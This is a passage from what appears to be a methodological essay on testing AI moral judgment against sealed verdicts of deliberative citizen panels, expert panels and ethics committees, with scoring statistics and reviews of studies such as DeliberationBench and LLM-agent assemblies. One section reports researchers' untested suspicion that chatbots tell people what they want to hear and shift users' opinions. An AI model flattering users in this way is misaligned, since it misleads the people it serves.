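The study is good evidence of perceived expertise, the term used in its title. Scientific American quotes a stronger claim from an early version of the paper, that language models have in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The ratings cannot establish this, because readers who have seen a fluent answer can no longer say what they would have concluded without it. The bridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues showed how easily ChatGPT's answer can sway such readers.

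Ratings also depend on how well an answer is written. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to human ones without knowing which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, notes that the human answers came from university students and attributes the preference to style. The same concern applies to Kilov and colleagues' finding that professional philosophers did no better than the public on new cases. The judges were members of the public comparing written answers, so the result may show only that the judges did not value what the philosophers had added.

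Using experts as raters removes some of these problems. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) included a panel of ethics experts among the people who rated GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), people with experience of ethical decisions read and compared the two. Such raters may be harder to impress with good prose, but they still start from the AI's account of the problem. If that account leaves out the two families who drank from the wells, the raters may not notice.

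These studies would be much more useful if the raters wrote down their own verdict and reasons before seeing any advice. The researchers could then compare those first verdicts with the AI's, and use the later ratings to measure how persuasive the advice was.

### Real ethics committees

Hospital ethics committees seem ideal for the test because they discuss real cases that no benchmark contains, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of their decisions with AI verdicts sealed in advance. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) measured what models prioritise in decisions about rare diseases and left a comparison with human experts to future work. Its researchers have begun working with ethics committees at academic medical centres on that comparison. They will need committee members who have not read their main result, already published, that the models put equal distribution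 of resources ahead of benefit to the patient.

Cancer specialists have come closer to the design, though on medical questions. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* compared the model's recommendations for 101 patients with the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on treatment. ChatGPT-4 matched the board in 76% of cases, and an independent specialist matched it in about 90%. Without the specialist's figure for comparison, 76% might have seemed a good result. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a study that gave two small models each patient's details before the board met. A hospital could likewise consult an AI before its ethics committee met, provided that the members didn't see the answer until they had voted.

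Ethics committees are harder to use as a comparison than tumour boards. Some do not give verdicts. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, studied a German hospital where the ethics service helps people talk through a case and may or may not recommend anything. When a service does make a recommendation, it is often a negotiated one. In *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology*, 21 of 27 consultations ended in a recommendation that everyone involved accepted, sometimes with a time limit or a date for a new evaluation. A two-week trial of treatment may be the best outcome for a divided family, but it does not show whether the committee thought continuing treatment was right.

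The committee also learns things during the consultation that the AI isn't given, such as a daughter's account of what her father used to say about ventilators. One solution is to have members read the same anonymised summary as the AI and each write a private verdict before the consultation begins. They can vote again afterwards, and the organisers can give the AI a second summary with the new facts. A staff member who will not attend the consultation should write both summaries, since the writer's choice of facts affects everyone who reads them.

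### Experts, citizens or both

Experts are the better choice when the answer depends on specialised knowledge or professional duties, or when a decision cannot wait for a jury. For example, whether a doctor may tell a patient's brother about a genetic disease depends on the risk to the brother and on the rules of confidentiality. When the facts are clear and people have to decide what matters more to them, it is better to ask citizens. How a health service should divide its budget between many small benefits and a few large ones is a question for the people who pay for it and depend on it. A panel of physicians could give a sensible answer but would lack the authority to settle the question for everyone else.

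Many cases contain both technical and moral questions, and organisers can separate them. In the island case, a toxicologist can say whether the wells could have caused the children's illness, and a lawyer can say whether the charity could keep such a promise. Neither is better qualified than anyone else to judge how many saved lives would justify keeping the families uninformed.

If organisers have enough money, they can give the whole case to an expert panel and a citizens' panel separately, then check whether the AI's sealed verdict matches both panels, one of them or neither.

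| The AI agrees with | Possible explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Both | All three are right, or all three share a mistake | Inspect the reasons in a sample of such cases |
| Only the experts | The citizens lacked some knowledge, or the AI and the experts learned the same arguments | Put the experts' reasons to new citizens |
| Only the citizens | The experts share a professional habit, or the others missed a technical point | Ask the experts which fact or rule decides the case |
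| Neither | The AI is wrong, or both panels overlooked something | Put the AI's reasons to fresh panels of both kinds |

A single panel would hide the case in the second row. An AI trained on the ethics literature might agree with ethicists in 90% of cases and with citizens in 60%, and organisers who had asked only ethicists would report the 90%. If new citizens agree with the experts after hearing their reasons, the first citizens probably lacked information. If they still disagree, the experts and the AI may share an assumption that people outside the profession reject.

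The expert and citizen panels have to be separate for this to work. They aren't separate in an ordinary citizens' assembly, where experts write the briefing papers and appear as witnesses. If the ethicists on the expert panel also brief the citizens, the citizens may repeat what they were told, and the organisers would then count one opinion twice.

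## Scoring the comparison

Counting each panel member's vote separately can also count one opinion many times. Fifteen of the 24 islanders voted against the charity's deal, but all 24 read the same briefing, questioned the same witnesses and deliberated with the retired headmaster. If he persuaded half of them, many of the 15 votes reflect his opinion. For scoring, the island case therefore counts as one verdict that the AI either matched or did not, rather than 15 separate ones.

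### One panel, one observation

That verdict was partly luck. Fifteen of the 23 votes cast (65%) were to reject the deal, but with so few voters, the share of all islanders who would reject it after the same three days could be anywhere from about 45% to 81%. A larger panel would narrow this range, but it would not show how much the verdict depends on the choice of witnesses, moderator and briefing. To find that out, the organisers need parallel panels, each with its own members, moderator and witnesses.

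Suppose the organisers could convene hundreds of panels on each case, and 90% of them would reach the same conclusion, called the long-run majority conclusion. Two panels agree if both reach it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both miss it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree 82% of the time. An AI that always gave this conclusion would match a single panel 90% of the time, and no AI could do better except by luck.

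An AI can therefore match a panel more often than a second panel would. A score of 88% would beat the second panel's 82%, but the AI might only be more consistent than a panel, without having better moral judgment. The long-run conclusion can also be wrong, for instance if every panel starts from the same prejudice.

In practice, nobody knows the 90% in advance, but the organisers can estimate it by running two panels on some of the cases. If the two agree on a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, the highest match rate an AI can expect is about

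(1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

For *a* = 0.82 this gives 0.90, and for *a* = 0.70 it gives 0.82. The formula assumes that every case divides panels to the same degree, so its result is slightly too high if some cases are harder than others. The estimate is also rough with few cases. With 20 cases run twice, a true agreement rate of 82% could easily appear as 65% or 95%.

### Repeated panels in practice

The closest thing to a long run of parallel citizen panels is a series of deliberative polls that eight electricity companies serving Texas held between 1996 and 1998. Each company brought together roughly 170 to 230 randomly chosen customers for a day or more to discuss how it should meet future demand. In *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) used the series to check whether the results depended on accidents such as an unusually charismatic expert. The participants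 heard from 231 experts, 141 of whom appeared at only one poll, and no expert appeared at every poll.

The first three polls are the easiest to compare because their questionnaires were almost the same. Luskin and colleagues combined the policy questions into 11 indices, each running from 0 to 1. The table gives the average for five of these indices before and after deliberation.

| Index | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
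|---|---|---|---|
| Build fossil-fuel plants | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| Import power | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.44 |
| Competition is good | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.58 → 0.38 |
| Reduce demand through efficiency | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| Use renewable energy | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.66 |

Opinion moved in the same direction in all three cities on all five, and on nine of the full 11. No individual question showed significant shifts in opposite directions in different cities. The conclusions were less consistent. The three groups ended on different sides of the midpoint on importing power and on competition. Participants also ranked four ways of meeting future demand, and those in Corpus Christi and Shreveport put efficiency first, while those in Abilene put renewable energy first.

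Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, call the process stable and replicable, and point out that support for efficiency as the first option rose in all eight polls. Their description fits how opinion moved better than where it ended up, since final opinions differed between polls. Some of those differences may be real, because customers in Abilene and Shreveport may want different things. But in the five later polls, where the organisers put deregulation on the agenda, support for it rose in some places and fell in others, mostly by too little to be significant. Both reports also come from people who helped to run the polls.

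Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) used a stricter design in a medical study, *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. They convened three panels of nine experts for each of two procedures, drawing the members at random from lists of nominees. The panels for each procedure rated the same clinical scenarios without contact with each other. Pairs of panels agreed in 94 to 96% of scenarios on whether it would be inappropriate to restore blood flow to a patient's heart by surgery or a similar procedure, and in 70 to 88% of scenarios on hysterectomy.

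The heart panels appear far more consistent, but kappa, the measure that allows for chance agreement, was 0.52 for the heart procedures and 0.51 for hysterectomy. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 95% and a kappa of 0.52 imply a chance agreement of about 90%. We would expect this if each panel called only about one scenario in 18 inappropriate, because two panels that nearly always say "not inappropriate" will nearly always agree. When the same heart panels judged whether the procedure was necessary, they agreed slightly less often (92 or 93%), but kappa was 0.83. An AI test in which panels reject almost every proposal would have the same problem, so the organisers should choose cases likely to produce both answers.

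Small differences between panels can also have large effects when their criteria are applied. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of procedures that counted as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels. Those panels were made up of experts with medical evidence to guide them, so citizens' panels on moral questions may well agree less.

Some citizen panels on a question of values have been repeated. *Addressing the affordability of cancer drugs* describes five two-day panels that met in four Canadian provinces in 2016. A sixth, national panel drew its members from the first five and from an earlier event in British Columbia, so it was not an independent repeat, though it could show whether people from different provinces could reach a common view.

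### How alike members become

The largest experiment on the influence of the group was run in the United States. Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, asked whether patients and doctors should be free to make any treatment decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. They randomly assigned people either to receive reading materials only or to join one of four kinds of deliberation, from a single two-hour meeting to a panel lasting two and a half days. In total, 961 people deliberated in 76 groups.

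Carman and colleagues calculated the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with the group they were in. It is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than members of different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. In this trial it was mostly below 0.02. If the correlation is *r*, a group of *m* members carries about as much information as this many people who never met:

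*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between the 24 islanders' private ratings were 0.02, they would give about as much information as ratings from 16 independent people. That number would fall to about four at a correlation of 0.2, and to one at a correlation of 1.

Counting a panel as one observation may therefore be too strict for private ratings, but it is still right for a joint verdict, since a panel produces only one. The low figure comes from groups that shared reading materials and whose facilitators followed detailed guides, so it does not reflect mistakes that the materials caused in every group. Carman and colleagues analysed individual survey answers, not group verdicts, so the trial does not show how often two panels would have voted the same way. An organiser with a single panel cannot calculate the correlation.

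### Baselines to beat

Suppose the organisers run 12 cases and the AI matches the panel on 10. That is impressive compared with flipping a coin, which would match 10 or more only 2% of the time, but a predictor that is right about the panel 75% of the time would match that many 39% of the time. Such a predictor would match 11 or more 16% of the time, so only a perfect 12 (3%) would be unusual for it.

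Simple methods may predict the panels' verdicts as accurately as the AI does. If panels reject three-quarters of all proposals, answering "not permissible" every time will be right three-quarters of the time. Another simple method is an ordinary opinion poll that asks the same questions of several hundred people who have not deliberated. An AI that can predict public opinion, but has no moral judgment beyond that, should do about as well as the poll.

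The Texas figures give some idea of how well a poll taken before deliberation can predict which side people will end up on. In the first three polls, deliberation significantly changed 27 of the 32 averages (11 indices in three cities, less one that the organisers left out in Corpus Christi). But only four averages crossed the midpoint, and a fifth stopped exactly on it. Predicting that every average would stay on its original side would therefore have been right for at least 27 of the 32. In the trial by Carman and colleagues, none of the six average attitudes among people who deliberated moved by more than 0.2 on a five-point scale, and none changed sides.

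A poll taken before deliberation predicts the outcome less accurately when the question is which of several options people will rank first. Before deliberation, renewable energy had the highest average ranking in Corpus Christi, Abilene and Shreveport, but afterwards it kept first place only in Abilene. Three results are too few to prove much, but questions with several close options probably give a better test than questions on which public opinion is already lopsided.

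A third baseline is a group of people who read the briefing but never meet. In the American trial, average scores on a knowledge test rose by 8 percentage points among people who only read the materials and by 12 among those who also deliberated. If the AI matches the readers as often as it matches the panel, the organisers have learned that it agrees with informed people, but they have no evidence that discussion adds anything to the check.

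To compare the AI with a poll, the organisers should look only at the cases where the two give different answers. If they agree on eight of the 12 cases, those eight can't show which one matches the panels better. Suppose the panels side with the AI on three of the other four. If coin flips decided those four cases, the AI would still win at least three of them 31% of the time, so its lead is only weak evidence that it matches panels better than the poll does, even though it may have matched 11 of the 12 panels.

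The organisers could learn more from the same budget by choosing cases where the AI and the poll differ. An outsider would have to select them, since the AI's verdicts are sealed. Anyone who knows the poll result and the selection rule can work out the AI's verdict, so the outsider should keep the poll results sealed too, or mix in some cases where the AI and the poll agree. The organisers should report the match rate separately for cases where the AI and the poll differ, since it will probably be lower than on ordinary ones.

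### How many cases it takes

Beating a baseline is easier than ranking two good AIs. Suppose that panels are right 70% of the time. An AI that is right 95% of the time matches them when both are right or both are wrong, which is

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68

An AI that is right 95% of the time matches the panels in 68% of cases, and one that is right 80% of the time matches them in 62%. The first AI makes a quarter as many mistakes as the second, but the panels' own errors reduce the 15-point gap in accuracy to a six-point gap in agreement.

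Over 12 cases, the better AI would come out ahead only about 55% of the time, tie 23% of the time and lose 22%. The organisers would need about 500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% significance level. This figure assumes that every question has one right answer out of two, that all cases are equally hard, that one panel considers each case, and that the panels and the AIs make their mistakes independently. At three cases per weekend, 500 cases would take 167 juries.

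Running several parallel panels on each case and taking their majority verdict reduces noise, but not enough to save money. The table is based on the same assumptions, plus the assumption that panels on the same case err independently.

| Panels per case | How often their majority is right | Cases needed | Panel verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | About 500 | About 500 |
| 3 | 78% | About 245 | About 740 |
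| 5 | 84% | About 175 | About 870 |

To rank AIs, the organisers will learn more from adding a new case than from giving the same case to a second panel, especially when the panels share a briefing, because they will then share some errors too. The organisers do need some repeated cases to estimate the highest score an AI could get, so a sensible plan is to give most cases to one panel and a random subset to two.

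Coarser questions require fewer cases. About 60 are enough to distinguish an AI that is right 95% of the time from a coin flip. Twelve cases can identify an AI that disagrees with panels on nearly everything, but a ranking of AIs based on so few would be mostly noise.

### Direction of change

A verdict is only one bit of information from three days of discussion. The organisers can score more than the verdict, but each score needs its own baseline.

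| What to score | The islanders | The AI's sealed entry | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 15 to 8 against | "Not permissible" | The majority in an earlier poll |
| Direction of change | Average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.8 | A rating of 3 | The change among people who only read the briefing |
| Distribution of votes | 65% of votes against | A predicted split, such as 16 to 8 | The split in an earlier poll |
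| Reasons | Each member's list | The AI's list | The overlap between members' own lists |

The islanders moved towards the AI's rating. Scoring this movement gives the AI no credit for matching the public's starting opinion, which a poll already measures. In Texas, the direction of change was also at least as repeatable as the final position.

But the movement has to be large enough to measure. If individual members' changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average change of 24 members has a standard error of about 0.4. The islanders' shift of 0.8 is about twice that, just enough to distinguish it from noise, and many moral cases may produce smaller shifts. In the trial by Carman and colleagues, every group discussed whether to favour a large hospital with better results or a small local one, a case the researchers had designed around moral trade-offs. Some participants put clinical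 results first, and others preferred personal care near home. Attitudes on this case did not shift significantly compared with those of people who had only read the materials, so there was no clear direction for an AI to match.

Group polarization can also produce a match, because the AI's rating of 3 was further out on the side the islanders already leaned toward. Cases where the AI's rating lies on the other side of the panel's starting average are more informative, because polarization would move the panel away from that rating.

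### Distribution of votes

An AI that predicted the islanders would vote 16 to 8 estimated their disagreement more accurately than one that predicted 23 to 1, although both predicted the verdict correctly. The organisers can score this by comparing the predicted and actual vote shares. If members give ratings, the organisers can sort the predicted and actual ratings from lowest to highest, pair them in order, and average the gaps. Comparing only the average ratings would miss the difference between a panel whose members all choose 5 and one that splits evenly between 2 and 8.

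The AI can also state the probability that the panel will reject the deal. A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the panel rejects the deal and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If panels reject 70% of deals like this one, an AI that says 70% will average 0.21, one that says 50% will average 0.25, and one that says 100% will average 0.30. An AI therefore gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

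All these scores measure prediction, so they belong with the AI's sealed forecast of the panel, not with its own moral verdict.

### Reasons

The AI and the panel can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one item from the study by Machidon and colleagues, a driver says he shouldn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three human annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties and excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), and the leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%).

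Machidon and colleagues interpret this as moral overreach, in which the models respond to the theft rather than the question about the toll. They may be right, but the form allowed only one main classification, and an excuse can be both irrelevant and an admission of wrongdoing. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in how people and models read the form.

When judges may choose several reasons, the organisers can use *Jaccard overlap*, the number of reasons both chose divided by the number that either chose. If the AI cites honesty and harm, and an islander cites honesty, fairness and gratitude, they share one reason out of four, for a score of 0.25. In the study, the overlap between people and models on the principles behind duties and excuses averaged 0.235, which is low but close to the annotators' overlap with one another, 0.265.

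A verdict score doesn't measure how closely a model's reasons match people's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human majority almost equally often, but Gemini's overall pattern of reasons was considerably further from people's than Claude's was.

For a panel, the organisers should fix the list of reasons before anyone opens the envelope. Each member should then privately tick their own reasons, because a joint statement may include reasons only one drafter cared about. If members or the AI write in their own words, two people should sort the reasons into categories without knowing which came from the AI. The list also needs a space for reasons nobody anticipated, or the score will leave out the panel's most original argument.

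### The Deliberative Reason Index

Jaccard overlap compares lists of reasons but ignores whether the reasons fit the conclusions. Political scientists measure that fit with the *Deliberative Reason Index* (DRI), which *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) develops and applies to 19 deliberative forums. Before and after the discussion, participants rate how much they agree with typically 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a smaller number of policy options.

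The index then compares every pair of participants in two ways: how similar their views on the statements are, and how similar their rankings of the options are. Both comparisons use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two people put everything in the same order and −1 when their orders are exactly reversed. If two people see the considerations alike, they should also rank the options alike, and if they see the considerations differently, they should rank the options differently. The index falls as the gap between the two correlations grows. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

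DRI = 1 − (2 / *n*) × Σ |ρ(C*i*, C*j*) − ρ(P*i*, P*j*)|

C stands for a participant's views on the considerations, P for the ranking of options (preferences), ρ for Spearman's correlation, and *n* for the number of pairs. The sum runs over all pairs, so the index is 1 minus twice the average gap.

In this example, three islanders rank four statements by how much they agree with them, and three options by preference. Ida agrees most that the families have a right to the truth, then that secrecy would damage trust in the charity, then that a second ambulance would save lives, and least that the pollution is too old to matter. Joe has the same order, except that he puts saving lives above trust. Kit's order is the reverse of Ida's. Before the discussion, Ida's first choice is to refuse the money, her second is to ask for new terms, and her last is to accept. Joe and Kit rank the options in the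 opposite order. During the discussion, Joe realises that accepting conflicts with what he cares about most, and he adopts Ida's ranking of the options. Nobody changes their views on the statements.

| Pair | Similarity on statements | Similarity on options, before | Gap before | Similarity on options, after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida and Joe | 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ida and Kit | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
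| Joe and Kit | −0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | −1 | 0.2 |

The average gap falls from 1.2 to 0.13, and the index rises from −1.4 to 0.73. Kit still wants to accept the money, so the three have not reached a consensus, but they have come closer to what Flechtner calls *meta-consensus*, a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the options.

The example also shows that the formula does not match its stated range. Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but a gap can be as large as 2, so the formula can produce values as low as −3. Without the factor of 2, the range would be exactly −1 to 1. Organisers who use the index should state which version they calculated so that others can compare figures.

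A panel can score highly and still reach the wrong conclusion, as a panel in 1700 could have done on the duties of wives with a score close to 1. The index would also have risen if Joe had kept his ranking and talked himself into Kit's view of the considerations. The index needs several options. When the only choices are "permissible" and "not permissible", the correlation between two people's rankings can only be 1 or −1, so a pair who share most but not all of their considerations will show a gap however well they have reasoned.

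The index gives the whole panel one score before the discussion and one after it. To include the AI, the organisers could give it the same statements and options, seal its answers, and calculate its gap with each member. If the AI's answers match Ida's, its gaps with Ida, Joe and Kit after the discussion are 0, 0.2 and 0. It disagrees with Kit about what to do, but in the way their different priorities would predict. If it shares Ida's priorities but would accept the money, the gaps are 2, 1.8 and 2, and the organisers should look for what led it from those priorities to that conclusion.

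## The closest experiments so far

No published study seems to combine sealed AI verdicts, new moral cases and a panel that deliberates without AI. The closest experiments either use results from panels that met years ago or replace the panel with language models.

### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

For DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with several hundred participants. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online, asked for their opinions on the proposals in one of 12 topics, and had each person chat with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again. The researchers gave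 the models no instructions except to keep their names secret, because they wanted to measure the influence of an ordinary chatbot, not one instructed to persuade.

If chatbots influence people much as deliberation does, the proposals that gained support after the chats should mostly be the ones that gained support in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues found such a link both for the 29 proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for the 36 on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed. They found no significant link among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

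The link could be weak despite the low p-value. A simple count would also give a p-value of about 0.02 if the chatbots had moved opinion in the same direction as the polls on 21 of 29 proposals and in the opposite direction on the other eight. The comparison with the travel group is also less decisive than it looks, because only a quarter of participants were in that group. Its average changes were therefore about 1.7 times as noisy, and noise can hide a link. Still, talking about hotels for ten minutes is unlikely to move opinions on ranked-choice voting in a consistent direction.

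The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of quality. People's ratings of an AI adviser may therefore poorly predict how much it influences them.

### Influence is not a verdict

The researchers measured how people's opinions changed after they talked to the models, but did not compare the models' own opinions of the proposals with the polls. In the island case, a chatbot might set out the arguments so fairly that its readers' average fell from 4.6 to 3.8, as the panel's did, and still answer "permissible" when asked for its own verdict. Another might reach the panel's conclusion but argue for it so badly that readers moved the other way.

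The models could also have learned from the polls, because the results were public before the experiment began. At least one of the four panels, the 2021 climate poll, did not deliberate entirely without AI.

Most of the proposals concern policy, such as whether to tax capital gains like wages. A few are close to ordinary moral questions. One is that people should be able to use a chatbot to help with a relationship without the other person knowing. A panel's answer depends partly on its view of deception, so this kind of poll could include moral cases with little change to its format.

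Sealed verdicts would also be easy to add. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has run more than 150 deliberative polls. Before the next one, an outsider could give the questionnaire to several models and seal their ratings and their forecasts of how opinion will shift. The poll could then go ahead much as planned, with human moderators and a rule against chatbots.

Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to score well on DeliberationBench, partly because a chatbot might sometimes lead people to a better opinion than the poll did.

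### Did the chats drive people apart?

The spread of opinion, measured as the standard deviation of participants' ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1 points after the chatbot conversations and fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the chatbot conversations.

Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell people what they want to hear more often than a human opponent would, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who chats alone never has to answer a person who disagrees, so opinions might fail to converge even if the chatbot were frank.

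The evidence for a difference in spread is weaker than the evidence that opinions moved in similar directions. The spread did not rise significantly more after chats about the proposals than after chats about travel (p = 0.07), so answering the same questions twice may explain some of the increase. Human deliberation doesn't always narrow opinion either. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes deliberation events in which the control groups consistently converged, while the groups that deliberated converged on some issues and diverged on others. A discussion therefore hasn't necessarily gone wrong if its members end up further apart.

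*Beyond Polarization* also offers some evidence about why groups change their opinions. At an event with 617 people in 116 groups, the support that members expressed for a proposal strongly predicted how their group's opinion shifted afterwards. The link was stronger when members justified their statements well, but it was no stronger when their arguments were new. This is consistent with panels responding to good reasons. But people who justify their views well may also be more confident or better educated, and the group may have been responding to those traits.

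### Models compared with past assemblies

Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), in *An Emergent Understanding of Human-AI Collaboration in Deliberation*, gave 54 models the survey questions from 24 deliberations on 19 topics and compared their answers with those of 526 people who had taken part. They used the Deliberative Reason Index, which is high when people who see the considerations alike also rank the options alike. According to Flechtner, the models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34, and people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases.

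These averages hide large differences between models. People consistently did better than 23 of the 54 models, but the other 31 did about as well as people on average. If those 31 averaged 0.30, for example, the weaker 23 would have to average about 0.02 for the overall average to be 0.18. Newer models, larger ones and those that reason before answering were not reliably better than the rest, so organisers cannot predict how well a model will do from its release date.

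The people also had an advantage because they answered after deliberating, while the models answered without discussion and without reading what the participants had said. In the 12 assemblies that Flechtner studied, deliberation raised the index by 0.099 on average. If the 24 cases had similar gains, the people would have scored about 0.24 before they deliberated, and most of their lead over the models would disappear. This estimate is rough because the two sets of cases differ.

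Flechtner argues that in some cases where models matched people, the topic was hard for both, since the people had scored unusually low. That may be right, but discounting cases where people did badly, without also looking for cases where they did unusually well, biases the comparison in people's favour.

Models seem to have done much worse on the regulation of human genome editing, a topic with obvious moral content. Veri and Niemeyer report in *Triage Against the Machine* that AI did well on specific matters but scored far below human deliberators on the index. Sometimes it failed to anticipate how the participants connected their reasons to their preferences, and sometimes it failed to bring the relevant considerations together as they did.

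None of these scores shows how often a model reached the same conclusion as the citizens, which the island test also needs to measure. A model could agree with most of an assembly about what to do and still score badly, because its views on the considerations would have led the citizens to a different choice. It could also score well while disagreeing with most of them.

### Assemblies made of language models

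Flechtner replaced all the citizens with AI agents. In each run, five agents acted as a citizens' assembly on a topic that a real one had discussed. They answered a survey, spoke in turn for two rounds, and answered the survey again. Nine of the 11 line-ups consisted of five copies of one model, such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. The other two mixed models from different developers.

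Each line-up covered 12 topics under three conditions, with five repeats, for a total of 1,980 runs across all line-ups. In one condition, the agents answered the survey twice without talking. In another, their prompt contained only an instruction to deliberate. In the third, it also contained instructions to give reasons, consider other perspectives, seek the common good and avoid premature consensus.

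| | AI groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in the index, with detailed instructions | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Average distance between members' answers, before | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that distance | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

Software scored discussion quality on features such as respect, justification and engagement with opposing views. The human figure for quality comes from Europolis, a European deliberative poll, and the other human figures come from the 12 real assemblies.

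Flechtner describes the AI discussions as "procedurally excellent, epistemically shallow". The agents were polite, gave reasons and built on one another's points, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing separate parts of the same view. Flechtner thinks the models have little to reconcile because they share an outlook learned from overlapping training data. He concludes that AI can support human deliberation, for instance by translating or summarising information, but that nobody should yet treat it as a participant whose reasoning carries independent weight.

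The index rose most, by about 0.24, on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging policy in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner takes this as a sign that AI deliberation works on practical questions and fails on ethically contested ones, though he calls the findings for individual topics only suggestive. That division is also debatable, because some of the real participants in Fremantle considered the bridge irreplaceable heritage and so probably did not see the question as merely practical.

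### How much the AI assemblies prove

Allowing for the choice of topics, the AI gain in the index could plausibly lie between −0.004 and 0.076, and the human gain between 0.026 and 0.196. These ranges overlap, so the apparent threefold difference could be much smaller. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which presents the same 1,980 runs, calls the AI gain small but reliable, but says it does not hold after a correction for the number of topics. The AI gain is therefore fairly clear across these runs but might not appear on 12 other topics.

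A small gain may also be less of a failing than it seems. If the agents begin with a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the options, as Flechtner suggests, they have less to gain from talking, just as people who already understood one another perfectly would show no gain.

More fundamentally, the index measures consistency, not correctness, so a score can't show whether a conclusion is right or wrong. Flechtner accepts that the index captures an outward sign of good reasoning rather than the reasoning itself, and treats a rise in it as necessary but not sufficient for deliberation.

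The low diversity is partly due to how he chose the groups. Five copies of one model, with randomness set to its minimum, are like one person answering five times. The mixed groups started with an average distance of about 9.5, which is roughly half the human figure instead of a third but still a large shortfall.

Flechtner also tried to make the agents more diverse. For three topics, he sorted the real participants into five clusters by their views, had a model write a description of each outlook, and gave one to each agent. The distance between agents' answers rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. In the human assemblies on these topics, deliberation had brought people closer on the considerations and even more so on the policy options. The agents came closer on the considerations by almost as much as the people had, but not on the options.

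Two features of this pilot could explain much of the result. Each cluster received one agent whatever its size, so in the group on Australia's energy future, three of the five agents represented only five of the 29 people. The prompt also told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in both the discussion and the surveys. An agent that followed this instruction would tend to keep its preferred policy, whatever it heard.

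Another limitation is that the models date from late 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. The simulation software is public, so researchers can rerun the study with current models, although the human results they would compare them with are no longer new.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about AI discussion. In its four studies, three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made better collective judgments after talking than when the researchers combined their separate answers. The models also kept some of the improvement in their individual judgments. The paper stresses that the models must come from different families, which fits Flechtner's concern about diversity.

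But the uses it proposes include forecasting and monitoring stronger AI systems. AI groups could be good at finding answers that can be checked and still be a poor substitute for a panel on moral questions.

### Simulated citizens

If a simulation could predict what a real panel would conclude, organisers could avoid paying to convene one. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, using newer models, including GPT-6-sol. They gave the models 640 fictional Korean identities, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked each identity eight policy questions from national surveys.

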